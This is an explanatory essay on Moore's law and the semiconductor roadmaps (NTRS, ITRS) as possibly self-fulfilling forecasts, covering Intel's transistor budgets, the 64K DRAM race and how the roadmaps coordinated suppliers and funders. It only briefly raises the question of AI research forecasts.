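# Moore's law and semiconductor roadmaps as self-fulfilling forecasts, and whether AI research forecasts could work the same way

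## What Moore's law and the chip roadmaps predicted

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran Fairchild Semiconductor's research laboratory and later co-founded Intel, first made it in 1965, for the ten years to 1975. He and others restated it several times with different intervals, and firms came to treat it as a target to reach by a set date. From 1992 the industry also wrote joint roadmaps, which set out what each part of chip manufacturing must achieve, and by when, for the next several generations of chips. Chips went on improving exponentially for decades. Historians and economists disagree about how much of that improvement happened because people had forecast it. The same question now arises for forecasts of AI research, including AI systems' forecasts of which research directions will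 succeed.

### Chips, wafers, yield and nodes

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds many electronic components, mostly transistors (tiny switches), and the wiring that connects them. Before integrated circuits, manufacturers made transistors one by one and then wired them together.

Factories make chips in batches on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Wafers were about an inch across in 1965, and by the time of Moore's 2006 retrospective, *Moore's Law at 40*, the industry was using 300-millimetre wafers. After processing, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dice, each holding one circuit. Flaws in the silicon or processing errors ruin some of the dice, and the share that works is called the yield. Yield strongly affects cost because the factory pays to process the whole wafer but can sell only the working dice.

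Lithography puts the circuit pattern on the wafer. Light passes through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then remove or add material where the pattern requires. Finer patterns mean smaller components, so more of them fit into the same area. The economist Kenneth Flamm considers lithography the technology that has, in many respects, set the pace for all the others. His *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) defines a technology node as a new generation of lithographic equipment together with the other equipment and materials it needs. Each node has typically shrunk the smallest feature by about 30 percent, so a component takes up about half the area it did before (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Engineers name nodes after a feature size, such as 250 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), though in recent generations the name no longer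 matches any measurement on the chip.

### The 1965 argument

Moore's original argument was about cost. In the mid-1960s the armed forces bought most integrated circuits, which cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Moore recalled that in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) he wanted to persuade readers that integration would become the cheap way to make electronics. He argued that the package around a chip cost far more than the silicon inside it, so doubling the number of components in one package nearly halved the cost of each. But every added component could also fail, and past some point the falling yield pushed the cost per component up again. The cost per component was therefore lowest at some number in between.

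A simplified formula (not Moore's own) shows how this works. Suppose a chip costs *C* to make however many components it holds, and each component independently has a small chance *d* of a fatal defect. A chip with *n* components then works with probability of about e^(−*dn*), and the cost per component, counting only working chips, is

*C* / (*n* · e^(−*dn*)).

The cost per component is lowest at *n* = 1/*d*. With one defect per fifty components, that is 50 components per chip, which happens to be Moore's figure for 1965. Halving the defect rate raises that number to 100 and halves the minimum cost per component. As manufacturing improves, the whole cost curve drops and its lowest point moves towards bigger circuits.

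Sceptics at the time used a cruder yield calculation. They argued that only 10 to 20 percent of transistors worked, so a circuit of eight would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or less than three in a million. Moore answered that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of single devices, and that raising yields further required no fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed."

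He then put numbers on the cheapest point: 50 components in 1965, about 1,000 in 1970 (at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component) and 65,000 in 1975. The last figure comes from a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line starts with Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, a single component. One doubling a year gives 64 by 1965, close to the device of about sixty components that Fairchild then had in its laboratory. Ten more doublings multiply that by 1,024:

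64 → 128 → 256 → 512 → 1,024 → 2,048 → 4,096 → 8,192 → 16,384 → 32,768 → 65,536.

The article's figure for 1970 is not on this line, which passes through 2,048 that year. Moore's extrapolation was rough, and he later wrote that he had never expected it to be very precise.

The forecast in Moore's article did not depend on shrinking anything, as Flamm points out. Moore calculated that existing techniques could fit 500 components along an inch, or a quarter of a million in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. The forecast was also conditional. Under the heading "Day of Reckoning", Moore asked in what circumstances anyone *should* build such circuits, and he allowed that large systems might be cheaper to build from smaller, separately packaged chips. He was describing what engineers could do if firms found it worth paying for. The forecast could therefore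 influence what firms built, because what they find worth paying for depends partly on what they expect customers and competitors to do.

### The later versions

Ten years later, Moore (1975) lengthened his predicted doubling time in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He expected cleverer circuit design, one source of increased density, to stop contributing, and suggested that the rate "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

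The version of Moore's law that most people know came from the memory chip called DRAM rather than from either text. Manufacturers first produced DRAM in 1970, with room for 1,024 bits, and it became the usual yardstick. A new generation typically arrived every three years and held four times as much as the one before, which amounts to doubling every eighteen months. Engineers and journalists adopted that rate as Moore's law. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, traced the eighteen months to the 1975 speech, but the published text of the speech gives two years. Flamm describes the eighteen-month version as folklore, which seems the better account.

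To convert a doubling time of *T* years into a yearly growth factor, take 2^(1/*T*).

| Version | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965: doubling every year | 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975: doubling every two years | 24 months | 41% | 32-fold |
| Fourfold every three years (in circulation by 1996) | 18 months | 59% | about 100-fold |

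From the same starting point, ten years of growth at the 1965 rate gives 32 times as many components per chip as ten years at the 1975 rate. A claim that Moore's law "held" over some period therefore means little unless the speaker says which version they mean. People also use the name more loosely. Moore observed that they came to apply it to almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

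All three versions count components, and a count does not fix a cost. A chip with four times the components could be the size of a pizza and cost more per component than the old one. To get from counts to costs, Flamm uses an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per unit of silicon area × area per chip) / components per chip.

Over one three-year generation, the number of components on a chip quadruples. The new node halves the area of each component, so the chip only doubles in area. If the cost of processing a given area of good silicon stays constant, which Flamm thought roughly right for the period up to the late 1990s, the cost per component halves in three years, a fall of about 21 percent a year. Without the new node, four times the components would need four times the area, and the cost per component would not fall. Much of the economic effect of Moore's law therefore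 depended on the timetable for new nodes, which the roadmaps set out.

### The roadmaps

Chipmakers did not begin with a timetable. Moore wrote that the industry at first paid no explicit attention to its pace, then noticed the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it, and finally made a new generation every three years a formal goal in its international roadmap. The main dates are these:

- **1987:** US chipmakers found SEMATECH, a research consortium that later helps to run the roadmaps. The Defense Department pays half its costs until 1996.
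- **1992:** The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, starts the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS).
- **1998:** A committee that since 1997 has included organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan publishes the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).
- **2016:** The ITRS ends. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) follows it, under the engineers' professional body, the IEEE.

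The ITRS looked up to fifteen years ahead, and until 2013 its committee revised it fully in odd-numbered years and partly in the years between. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022), the roadmap's purpose was to build international consensus by forecasting the candidate technologies that the industry *should* develop. The roadmaps therefore combined prediction with instruction. Moore's article had estimated where costs would lead. A roadmap entry for a node fifteen years off was also an estimate, but equipment makers used it as guidance on what to work on as well.

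### What would make such a forecast self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the self-fulfilling prophecy its name and its standard example. In Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, the queue alarms the rest, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. The prophecy was false when people first believed it, but they made it true by acting on that belief. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. He also notes the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

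Denser chips would no doubt have come eventually, so a forecast counts as self-fulfilling here if its publication causes actions that make it true when it would otherwise have been false *or true only later*. This definition omits a condition that some sociologists require. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reserves the term for cases where at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on and think that their belief merely reflects the facts. It excludes driving on the left in Britain, because every driver knows that the practice rests on what other drivers expect. Chipmakers were often more like these drivers than like depositors in a bank run. Moore said in 1996, as quoted by Schaller, that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they left the curve: "So it sort of drives itself." By Biggs's definition, that looks more like a convention than a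 prophecy, although he grants that people acting on a theory of society may partly understand their own role in making it come true.

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it and act on it, even though the forecaster does not control them and they owe the forecaster nothing. An ordinary forecast, if correct, comes true whether or not anyone hears it. A plan comes true because its maker has the means to carry it out and does so, as when a chipmaker schedules a new factory and builds it. A promise puts its maker under an obligation to someone else, as when a supplier contracts to deliver a machine to a buyer by March. Roadmaps are hard to place in any one of these categories, since many of the people who wrote them worked for firms that would then act on them.

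A forecast is self-fulfilling, rather than merely correct, if progress would have been slower or gone in a different direction had nobody published it. Biggs describes the general test in the same way, as changing the belief while leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the outcome changes. Psychologists can do this with placebos and with teachers' expectations of their pupils. Nobody can rerun the semiconductor industry from 1965 without the forecast, and a good match between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the forecast was self-fulfilling, because a merely correct forecast would match just as well.

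Removing Moore's article alone might have changed little, because the expectation of much bigger and cheaper circuits was plainly common before he published it. Moore recalled a 1964 panel of executives at which Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted finished wafers at $10 each, and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million gates a year. These forecasts could not all be right, since together they implied that the whole industry would spend only $30,000 a year on manufacturing. Removing thirty years of shared targets and roadmaps would be a much larger change, and could well have affected the industry more.

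Historians and sociologists have explained Moore's law in several ways. One view is that it describes a natural trajectory, which engineers would have followed anyway because of the physics and economics of silicon. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie complained that most studies of information technology simply assumed this. The historian Cyrus Mody treats the law as a social convention, a pace that lasted because enough people organised their work around it. MacKenzie and Schaller favour the view that it was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which firms kept to the curve because they expected their rivals to. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) presents the law as a management tool that Moore designed to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat their competitors. On this account, he and his associates promoted it widely because Intel could not stay on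 the curve unless other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed.

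## How a forecast became a production target inside firms

Moore ran the laboratory that would have to develop many of the circuits he had predicted, so he could act on his own forecast. According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, he told his staff at Fairchild to double the complexity of their circuits every year. This was an ordinary plan, since Moore set the goal and the engineers worked for him. But he had no authority over Fairchild's customers or competitors, and a laboratory can develop a circuit that nobody sells.

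### The transistor budget at Intel

Moore kept using the plot of components against time at Intel, which he and Robert Noyce founded in 1968. Lécuyer describes how Intel's designers used it to set a transistor budget, the number of transistors they could expect the factory to fit on a chip by the time they finished designing it. Managers also used the plot to decide what manufacturing equipment to buy, and salespeople used it to sell chips that Intel had not yet made. Buying on this basis makes sense, because a firm designing a computer that will go on sale in two years cares more about the memory chip it will be able to buy then than about today's.

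Designers needed a budget because designing a processor took years. David House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business in the 1980s, compared the problem to duck shooting in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dave House* (2004): "you've got to shoot ahead of the duck." He gave Lécuyer the numbers in 2014. A processor took three years and nine months to design. If the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles every two years, then over that time it grows by a factor of

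2^(3.75/2) ≈ 3.7.

If a team designed a chip for what the factory could make on the first day, the chip would use little more than a quarter of what the factory could make by the time the team finished.

Aiming ahead deals with this for one chip but not for a series. If a single team began each processor when it finished the last, it would release one every three years and nine months. Shortly before each launch, Intel would still be selling a chip with about 27 percent of the transistors that the latest process allowed, and a competitor could already have launched a much better one. House's solution was to start a new design every two years, with another team, while the previous design was still in progress. The simplified calendar below shows how this works with two teams, counting the transistor budget in year 0 as 1.

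| Team | Starts design (year) | Finishes design (year) | Transistor budget to aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.75 | 3.7 |
| B | 2 | 5.75 | 7.3 |
| A | 4 | 7.75 | 14.7 |
| B | 6 | 9.75 | 29.3 |

Two teams take turns designing processors, so a new one appears every two years, with twice as many transistors as the one before. Team B has to begin in year 2, when team A's chip is still almost two years from completion and the process that will make team B's own chip may not exist yet. Team B therefore can't decide how many transistors to plan for based on what the factory can make today. It needs a forecast, and the process engineers need to work towards the same one, or the design won't match the manufacturing process.

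House recalled that Intel developed the process and the chip at the same time. Occasionally the process engineers couldn't deliver what the design assumed, and the designers had to change the chip. More often, he said, the process engineers offered something extra and asked whether the designers could use it. The budget was therefore an estimate that both groups kept revising. If the process engineers regularly had more to offer than the designers had planned for, the target alone didn't set the pace.

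Intel's customers also planned around its expectations. In the fourth quarter of each year, Intel gave them its processor prices for each quarter of the following year so they could work out what their own products would cost. It normally cut the price of a processor of a given speed by 30 percent over the year and introduced faster ones at higher prices.

Customers still had to buy the new generation, and in House's account of the move from Intel's 286 processor to the 386, the company used a forecast as a baseline and paid to beat it. House plotted how quickly buyers had moved from the 8086 to the 286 and found that the change to the 386 was following the same S-shaped curve. He then asked Andrew Grove, who ran the company, for $5 million to beat the curve. He argued that three percentage points of extra conversion would bring in $15 million, because an older part sold for around $45 and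 a new one for around $275. Intel spent the money on billboards and newspaper advertisements in twelve cities, showing the number 286 with a red cross sprayed over it. This infuriated IBM and Compaq, which had large stocks of 286 computers. Sales in twelve control cities stayed on the curve, while House remembered sales in the test cities being about 9 percent above the norm.

### The 64K memory chip

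Moore explained the penalty for a chipmaker that fell behind by comparing the business to selling land. Finished silicon had sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the industry. A firm one manufacturing generation behind gets about half as many components out of each acre, so each component costs more to make. Its products also perform worse, and the most profitable products have usually been the most advanced ones. Moore called the combination "competitively catastrophic".

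The penalty for arriving late was especially severe in memory, because one firm's chip could replace another's and buyers chose largely on price. A manufacturer's cost per chip fell quickly as its output rose, so the first firms to sell a new generation could build up volume while they had few competitors and then cut their prices. A late firm had to match those prices while its own costs were still high. If memory prices fell by 30 percent a year, the rate at which Intel cut the price of a given processor, a firm arriving two years late would find the price at about half its starting level (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

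The contest over the 64K DRAM, a memory chip holding 65,536 bits, shows how this worked. American firms led the first three generations, up to the 16K chip, which reached the market in 1976. That year Japan's trade ministry began funding Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba to develop the 64K chip, according to the Computer History Museum. The government covered about 40 percent of the programme's cost, and the work helped the firms most in manufacturing.

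Most of the American manufacturers then tried to get a head start on the next generation, the 256K chip, by using some of the new designs and processes it would need in their 64K chips. Almost all of them ran into unforeseen problems. The Japanese firms upgraded the 16K designs they already knew how to make, and sold the resulting 64K chips while developing more advanced ones. They reached the market almost two years before those American firms.

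Not every American firm was that late. Tsugio Makimoto, who organised Hitachi's project, recalls in a memoir published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan that Hitachi completed development in May 1979 and began increasing production at the start of 1981. In July 1981 the research company Dataquest ranked Hitachi first, at 200,000 chips a quarter, but Motorola was second with 125,000, ahead of Fujitsu. Motorola and Texas Instruments had kept up by redesigning their chips quickly and at enormous expense. Even so, according to a Japanese-language history from the same museum, Hitachi had 40 percent of the world market for 64K chips in 1981, and all the Japanese makers together had 69.5 percent.

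Before the Japanese firms arrived, a delay of this kind might have slowed the whole industry. If the few firms able to make a new memory chip all ran into trouble, their customers had to wait, and no firm lost much to the others. Once a second group of firms was working on the same chip by a different method, the new generation would be late only if both groups failed. Competition therefore kept the industry's pace steady even though many firms fell behind. It also put firms that tried to go faster at a disadvantage. The American firms were late because they had tried to do too much at once, and they would have done better with a more modest chip.

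The American firms lost partly because they were late, but also because the Japanese chips were of higher quality and their makers could rely on sales at home as well as on the subsidised research. The Japanese lead carried over into the next generation. According to a June 1983 newspaper report, *256K RAM chip samples out*, six Japanese companies were already shipping samples of the 256K chip to large potential customers, while Motorola, Western Electric, Texas Instruments and IBM were said to be at an advanced stage of development. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan records that Intel, which had pioneered DRAM, gave up making it in 1985.

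A firm that had fallen behind could still recover. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Toshiba’s Victory in Breaking “1M bit DRAM Wall”* describes how Fujitsu took the early lead in the one-megabit generation with a new memory cell, and how Toshiba, which had been lagging in the DRAM market, overtook it by keeping the older planar cell. "Catastrophic" was therefore too strong for a large company with other businesses to support it, though it may have been about right for a small firm that sold little except memory.

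The memory makers in the 64K contest didn't need to have read Moore. Each firm only needed to believe that its competitors would release a chip with four times the capacity around a certain date, which it could have inferred from the previous three generations. That belief gave it a strong reason to aim for the same date, which is how competition can make a forecast self-fulfilling. The contest is good evidence that competition enforced a steady pace, but much weaker evidence that Moore's forecast set that pace.

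### The Japanese timetable

According to Lécuyer, the Japanese firms had their own rule, which was to plan for four times the memory every three years. This matched the record so far, since the 1K chip had appeared in 1970, the 4K in 1973 and the 16K in 1976. At that pace, the 64K chip was due in 1979 and the 256K in 1982. Hitachi finished developing its 64K chip in 1979 but did not sell it until 1980, and the Japanese firms were sending out samples of the 256K chip in mid-1983. So they were perhaps a year behind the rule but still planning by it.

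The Japanese rule was still faster than the rate Moore had suggested in 1975, so an American firm keeping exactly to that rate would have fallen steadily behind a Japanese firm following the rule.

In 1983, eight years after Moore revised his forecast, Intel, the company he had co-founded, adopted the fourfold-every-three-years pace of its Japanese competitors. This is hard to fit into the usual story, in which Moore made a forecast and the industry then worked to fulfil it. The idea of planning by a fixed rate of improvement may well have owed something to Moore, but Intel took this particular rate from firms that were winning in the market. That also helps to explain why this version became so widely known as Moore's law.

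### Did firms plan by the law before the 1980s?

Intel seems to have been unusual among American firms in planning by Moore's law. Lécuyer found that Signetics, another Californian chipmaker, and most of the others took the law as reassurance that making denser chips would remain worthwhile, but did not derive product dates or transistor budgets from it. This fits what many of them did with the 64K chip, where they gave priority to getting ahead technically and let the date slip.

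A forecast can also affect what firms do by reassuring them. A manager who expects transistor density to keep rising for ten years will be more willing to pay for a new factory in a bad year than one who thinks progress is about to stop. If enough managers kept spending for this reason, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling even at firms that never used it as a schedule. But this effect is much weaker than that of a target with a date, and it is very hard to detect afterwards because firms don't record which factories they would have cancelled without the forecast.

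Moore told an interviewer in 2005 that he didn't think anybody had been planning a business around what he said in 1975, but Lécuyer's interviewees say that Intel did. The two accounts may be about different things. Moore was asked about one speech and its revised doubling time, whereas his colleagues were describing a plot that Intel updated and used for years, and may have had mainly its use in the 1980s in mind. In 1997, Moore said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* that the law "has become a self-fulfilling prophecy" in one respect, which suggests that he thought it had not always been one.

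One side may also have misremembered. Moore tended to play down how seriously he had meant his predictions. His colleagues were talking after the law had become famous, and could easily have overstated its part in decisions they had made for several reasons. Lécuyer also drew on archives, including Moore's papers at Stanford and Grove's speeches, but he conducted his interviews between 2010 and 2018, decades after most of the events. House told a similar story in 2004 and again in 2014 about aiming ahead, which makes it more likely that he was reporting a real practice. Both accounts still depend on one man's memory, and he could be vague about figures. He said "I don't know what the real numbers were" about the sums that Intel offered IBM and Compaq for advertising its processors.

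For the earliest years, the products of the time are better evidence than these memories. Moore's published plot has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, he explained in 1979, it was difficult to identify any product from those years that came close to the complexity then possible. These were the first three years after his article, and he spent most of them at Fairchild, where he had told his laboratory to double complexity annually. Manufacturing was improving faster than designers could find uses for it. Chips returned to the trend line at the start of the 1970s, probably in large part because of memory, which repeats the same small cell thousands of times and is therefore easy to design at high density. If the forecast had already been driving the industry, at least a few firms would probably have sold chips near the line in 1966 or 1967.

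The 1975 forecast provides a second test, since Intel had a product plan to match it. Moore predicted that the slowdown would wait until the end of the decade because he was counting on the charge-coupled devices (CCDs) that Intel was developing as memories, in which the active areas sit as close together as possible. He recalled that a 32-kilobit CCD memory was nearly ready for production, with 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit versions to follow. He was forecasting partly from his own company's plans, so even if complexity had followed his line, it would have been hard to tell whether the forecast had influenced the plans or only reflected them. But CCD memories were extremely sensitive to radiation, and a single alpha particle from the chip's packaging could wipe out several bits. Intel introduced only one CCD memory product, and the slowdown Moore had expected around 1980 began immediately.

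## How the roadmaps coordinated suppliers, rivals and public funders

A chipmaker could set its own transistor budget, but it depended on other companies for most of the machines and materials needed to meet it. Lithography is the clearest example. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Michael Polcari of IBM listed the parts of a lithography system: the light source, the condenser and projection lenses, the mask and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. All of these depend on the wavelength of the light, so when the industry moves to a shorter wavelength to print finer patterns, it needs new versions of them all at about the same time, and instruments that can measure the smaller features.

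These investments are complementary, because each firm's spending pays off only if the other firms spend too. Suppose a new node needs five new products from five suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. A supplier that finishes on time still has about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34) that chipmakers can't use its product yet because another supplier is late.

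Suppliers also have to start years ahead. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the planning workshops that SEMATECH's founders held in 1987 and 1988. The lithography group concluded that new exposure machines took so long to develop that companies had to choose quickly if they wanted to make 350-nanometre chips by 1993. Many American toolmakers were badly placed to make that choice. Moore told the National Research Council that their success often depended on a single machine. Such firms needed to know what chipmakers would want in five years, but antitrust law made chipmakers afraid to discuss it with one another.

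Moore recalled that once firms could talk through SEMATECH, they discovered that nearly all of them were heading in the same direction and working on the same problems. If he was right, the industry already agreed on much of what to develop. A shared schedule could still help firms avoid repeating each other's research and have the different parts of a node ready at the same time.

### MicroTech 2000

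The first attempt at a national schedule was more ambitious than the roadmaps that followed. In 1988 Congress created the National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors to devise an industry strategy. Its technology committee and the White House science office then held a workshop called MicroTech 2000. Nearly 100 people from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government considered whether American firms could have a 120-nanometre process by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The process was meant to be capable of making a one-gigabit SRAM, a memory chip that is faster than DRAM but holds less. Spencer and Seidel date the workshop to April 1991, as does Lécuyer, while Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, puts it in 1992. The earlier date is probably right, since the committee received the workshop's report in August 1991.

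According to Spencer and Seidel, people in the industry generally thought the technology could move this fast but questioned whether the acceleration would be worth the money. The advisory committee was about to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association to take over the work. The association formed a technology committee to write the industry's timetable, led by Moore, who had made the 1965 forecast and was then chairman of Intel.

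The people involved wanted a timetable for more than one reason. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association, who attended the first planning meeting in 1991, recalled in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004) that SEMATECH needed a new purpose and had no roadmap to guide the industry. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a delegate to the international roadmap committee, said that the first edition partly answered the government's question about what research the industry needed most urgently. The contributors therefore had reason to expect it to affect public spending.

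### How the working groups built the schedule

In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. They had a draft to work from, because small organising committees had circulated and revised one beforehand. It started from a table of overall figures for the current generation of chips and the next five, up to 2007. These are four of its rows:

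| Start of production | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (nanometres) | 500 | 350 | 250 | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| Bits per DRAM chip | 16M | 64M | 256M | 1G | 4G | 16G |
| DRAM chip area (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wafer processing cost ($ per cm²) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.50 |

The top row is mostly an extrapolation. Until the last step, each feature size is roughly the usual 0.7 times the one before, and the steps are three years apart. Moore had used much the same method in 1965, but the engineers went on to use their numbers differently.

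The table's entry for 1998 is 250 nanometres, down from 350, which makes room for (350/250)² = 1.96 times as many components in the same area. The table also has the DRAM chip growing to 1.6 times its previous area. Together these give 1.96 × 1.6 ≈ 3.1 times as many bits, but the table's target is four times as many. Memory cell designers had to supply the remaining factor of about 1.3 by making the cell more compact.

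The cost row adds another constraint. In the 1998 column, a DRAM chip of 3.2 square centimetres costs $12.16 to process at $3.80 per square centimetre, or 4.75 cents per megabit if every chip works. The same calculation for 1995 gives 12.2 cents per megabit, so the cost falls 61 percent in three years, or 27 percent a year. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's past productivity gains at 25 to 30 percent a year, which means the table continued the old trend in costs as well as in sizes.

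Eleven working groups turned these figures into requirements for their own fields, such as lithography, interconnect (the wiring on the chip), materials, packaging, and chip design and testing. They also divided up the processing cost, with 35 percent going to lithography, 25 percent to metal layers and etching, 20 percent to cleaning, 15 percent to furnaces and implanting, and 5 percent to measurement. Lithography's share of the 1998 figure was $1.33 per square centimetre, slightly less than the $1.37 for 1995, although engineers had to print features 29 percent smaller.

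The groups' plans had to fit together, because one group's solution could create a problem for another. The lithography group, for example, had to consult the interconnect and materials groups. At Irving, the groups alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed, and took any remaining disputes to an open debate at the end. Doering remembered lithography as the contentious subject, since people disagreed about which technology should replace the existing one. He called the first edition a "pretty rushed job" by later standards. The association published the results in two documents in 1993 and gave them away worldwide, including to the foreign competitors whose success had led American firms to cooperate.

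Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 edition, the first to be called the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. This time eight working groups settled most questions before the workshop, which lasted a day. The coordinating committee assumed that chips would go on quadrupling in complexity every three years for another fifteen years. Many experts thought this too difficult, but according to Spencer and Seidel, nobody could get agreement on a slower rate, so the committee kept Moore's law. The old rate survived partly because it was the only one everyone already knew. The committee kept the entry of 250 nanometres for 1998, changed 120 nanometres to 130, and added 70 nanometres for 2010.

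Engineers could plan this far ahead because transistors scale in an unusually predictable way. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor *k* makes the circuit run *k* times faster while its power use per unit of area stays the same. A target for feature size therefore implied rough targets for speed, voltage and power. Kyu argues in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* that roadmapping depended on this predictability, because engineers had to be able to calculate what a generation fifteen years away would require and tell where existing techniques would stop working.

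Neither is possible when people don't know which technology will work or what customers will use it for. The roadmap committee later faced this situation with "More than Moore" devices, such as sensors and radio components, which add functions to a chip package and don't necessarily improve by shrinking. *Industry-Wide Technology Road Mapping in Double Unknown* (Cogez, Kokshagina and colleagues, 2013) describes how the committee's experts instead looked for a "common unknown" and had to build a community of firms interested in working on it.

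### The colour code

Later editions used a colour code to show how close the industry was to meeting each requirement. A white cell in a table meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it. Yellow meant they knew of a solution but had not yet proved it in high-volume production. Red meant nobody knew of a manufacturable solution. Engineers called a column of red cells the "red brick wall".

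The colours roughly matched a division of labour that the 1994 edition had already set out. Kyu explains that companies were expected to pay for their own work on the first two generations, where most of the technology was well understood. Industry, universities and government would share the cost of the third and fourth, for which researchers had ideas but had not yet proved them. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would provide most of the money and leadership for the fifth. A red cell ten or more years away was therefore a suggestion to public funders as much as to firms.

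Kyu follows one row, the area of a DRAM memory cell, through successive editions. In 2001 the cell measured 0.135 square micrometres. The 2001 edition gave 0.0041 for 2013, about a thirty-third of the area, and marked it red. By 2007 engineers knew of a solution, based on a radically different transistor structure, and they had it ready by 2013. Kyu credits the early warning, which gave researchers twelve years. That is plausible, but engineers at the memory companies would presumably have noticed that their existing cell could not shrink forever. The marking was probably more useful to people outside those companies, who had no other way of knowing when the problem would become urgent.

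The committee could also change a requirement before its date arrived. The cell size required for 2005 was 0.038 square micrometres in the 2001 edition, 0.048 in the 2003 edition and 0.0514 in the 2005 edition. Because full revisions came every two years, a supplier that took several years to develop a machine might see its target change twice.

### From the document to the money

The roadmap committees could not give orders and had no research budget to hand out. Running the process cost about $1 million a year in the mid-1990s. Any larger effect had to come through other organisations' spending.

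Equipment and materials suppliers helped write the roadmap and could use it to plan their products. Doering told the National Research Council that the international roadmap had about 200 American participants. Almost half came from chipmakers and about 30 percent from suppliers. A toolmaker could therefore find out what its future customers wanted and object if it thought a request was impossible.

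The best evidence that suppliers acted on the roadmap is that toolmakers developed machines for 300-millimetre wafers before chipmakers were ready to buy them. The 1992 table allowed for any wafer diameter from 200 to 400 millimetres from 1998 onwards, and by 1994 the industry had settled on 300 millimetres for the 180- and 130-nanometre generations. One large company had led earlier changes in wafer size. IBM pioneered six-inch wafers, and Intel largely drove the size after that. By the 1990s the next step cost too much for any single firm, and Moore said that chipmakers had to move in "lock step" because toolmakers could not afford to develop a new generation of machines for both the old wafers and the new. The economist David Mowery said that toolmakers had based the timing of their 300-millimetre machines on the roadmap. Since they spent the money before chipmakers placed orders, those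 orders can't explain the spending, and the published date very likely did affect investment in this case.

SEMATECH could respond more directly because it had a budget and close links to the people writing the roadmap. Its planned budget was $200 million a year, and it put much of its effort into helping suppliers improve their machines. By the mid-1990s, Spencer and Seidel write, the roadmap had become SEMATECH's strategic plan, and its departments matched the technologies in the document. The 1992 roadmap concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing, packaging and computer modelling compared with the manufacturing process. That conclusion influenced the board's decision in 1993 to order new projects in those areas.

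The industry founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 to fund graduate-level research at universities. Grant applicants had to show that their proposals were relevant to the roadmap, which gave academics an incentive to work on its problems even if they had never attended a workshop. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the panel on which Doering spoke, put the industry's total spending on university research at nearly $100 million a year. Polcari observed that professors follow funding, and that when funding for semiconductor research fell, they and their students moved to other fields.

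The government used the roadmap to help set priorities for its own semiconductor research grants, but the evidence for this is thinner. Spencer and Seidel both worked for SEMATECH and had good reason to present the roadmap as influential, and Kyu notes that the published editions don't record specific funding programmes. The arrangement was also somewhat circular, because officials asked the industry what research it needed, and the companies that replied stood to benefit from the grants.

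A field could miss out on funding if no working group was responsible for it. In 1992 this happened to measurement, contamination control and other subjects that several groups needed. Companies often had no department in charge of them either. The 1994 edition noted that these subjects lacked a budget or a coordinator, and later editions gave several of them their own working groups.

### How this was legal

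Competitors who meet to agree on what they will develop, and by when, can look like a cartel. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, and a company that wins a private antitrust suit can collect three times its losses. In 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced both risks for joint research. As McFadden explained to the National Research Council, courts would judge the roadmap under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition, and the participants would not be liable for triple damages. A court could still have ruled against the companies if they had used the meetings to restrict competition.

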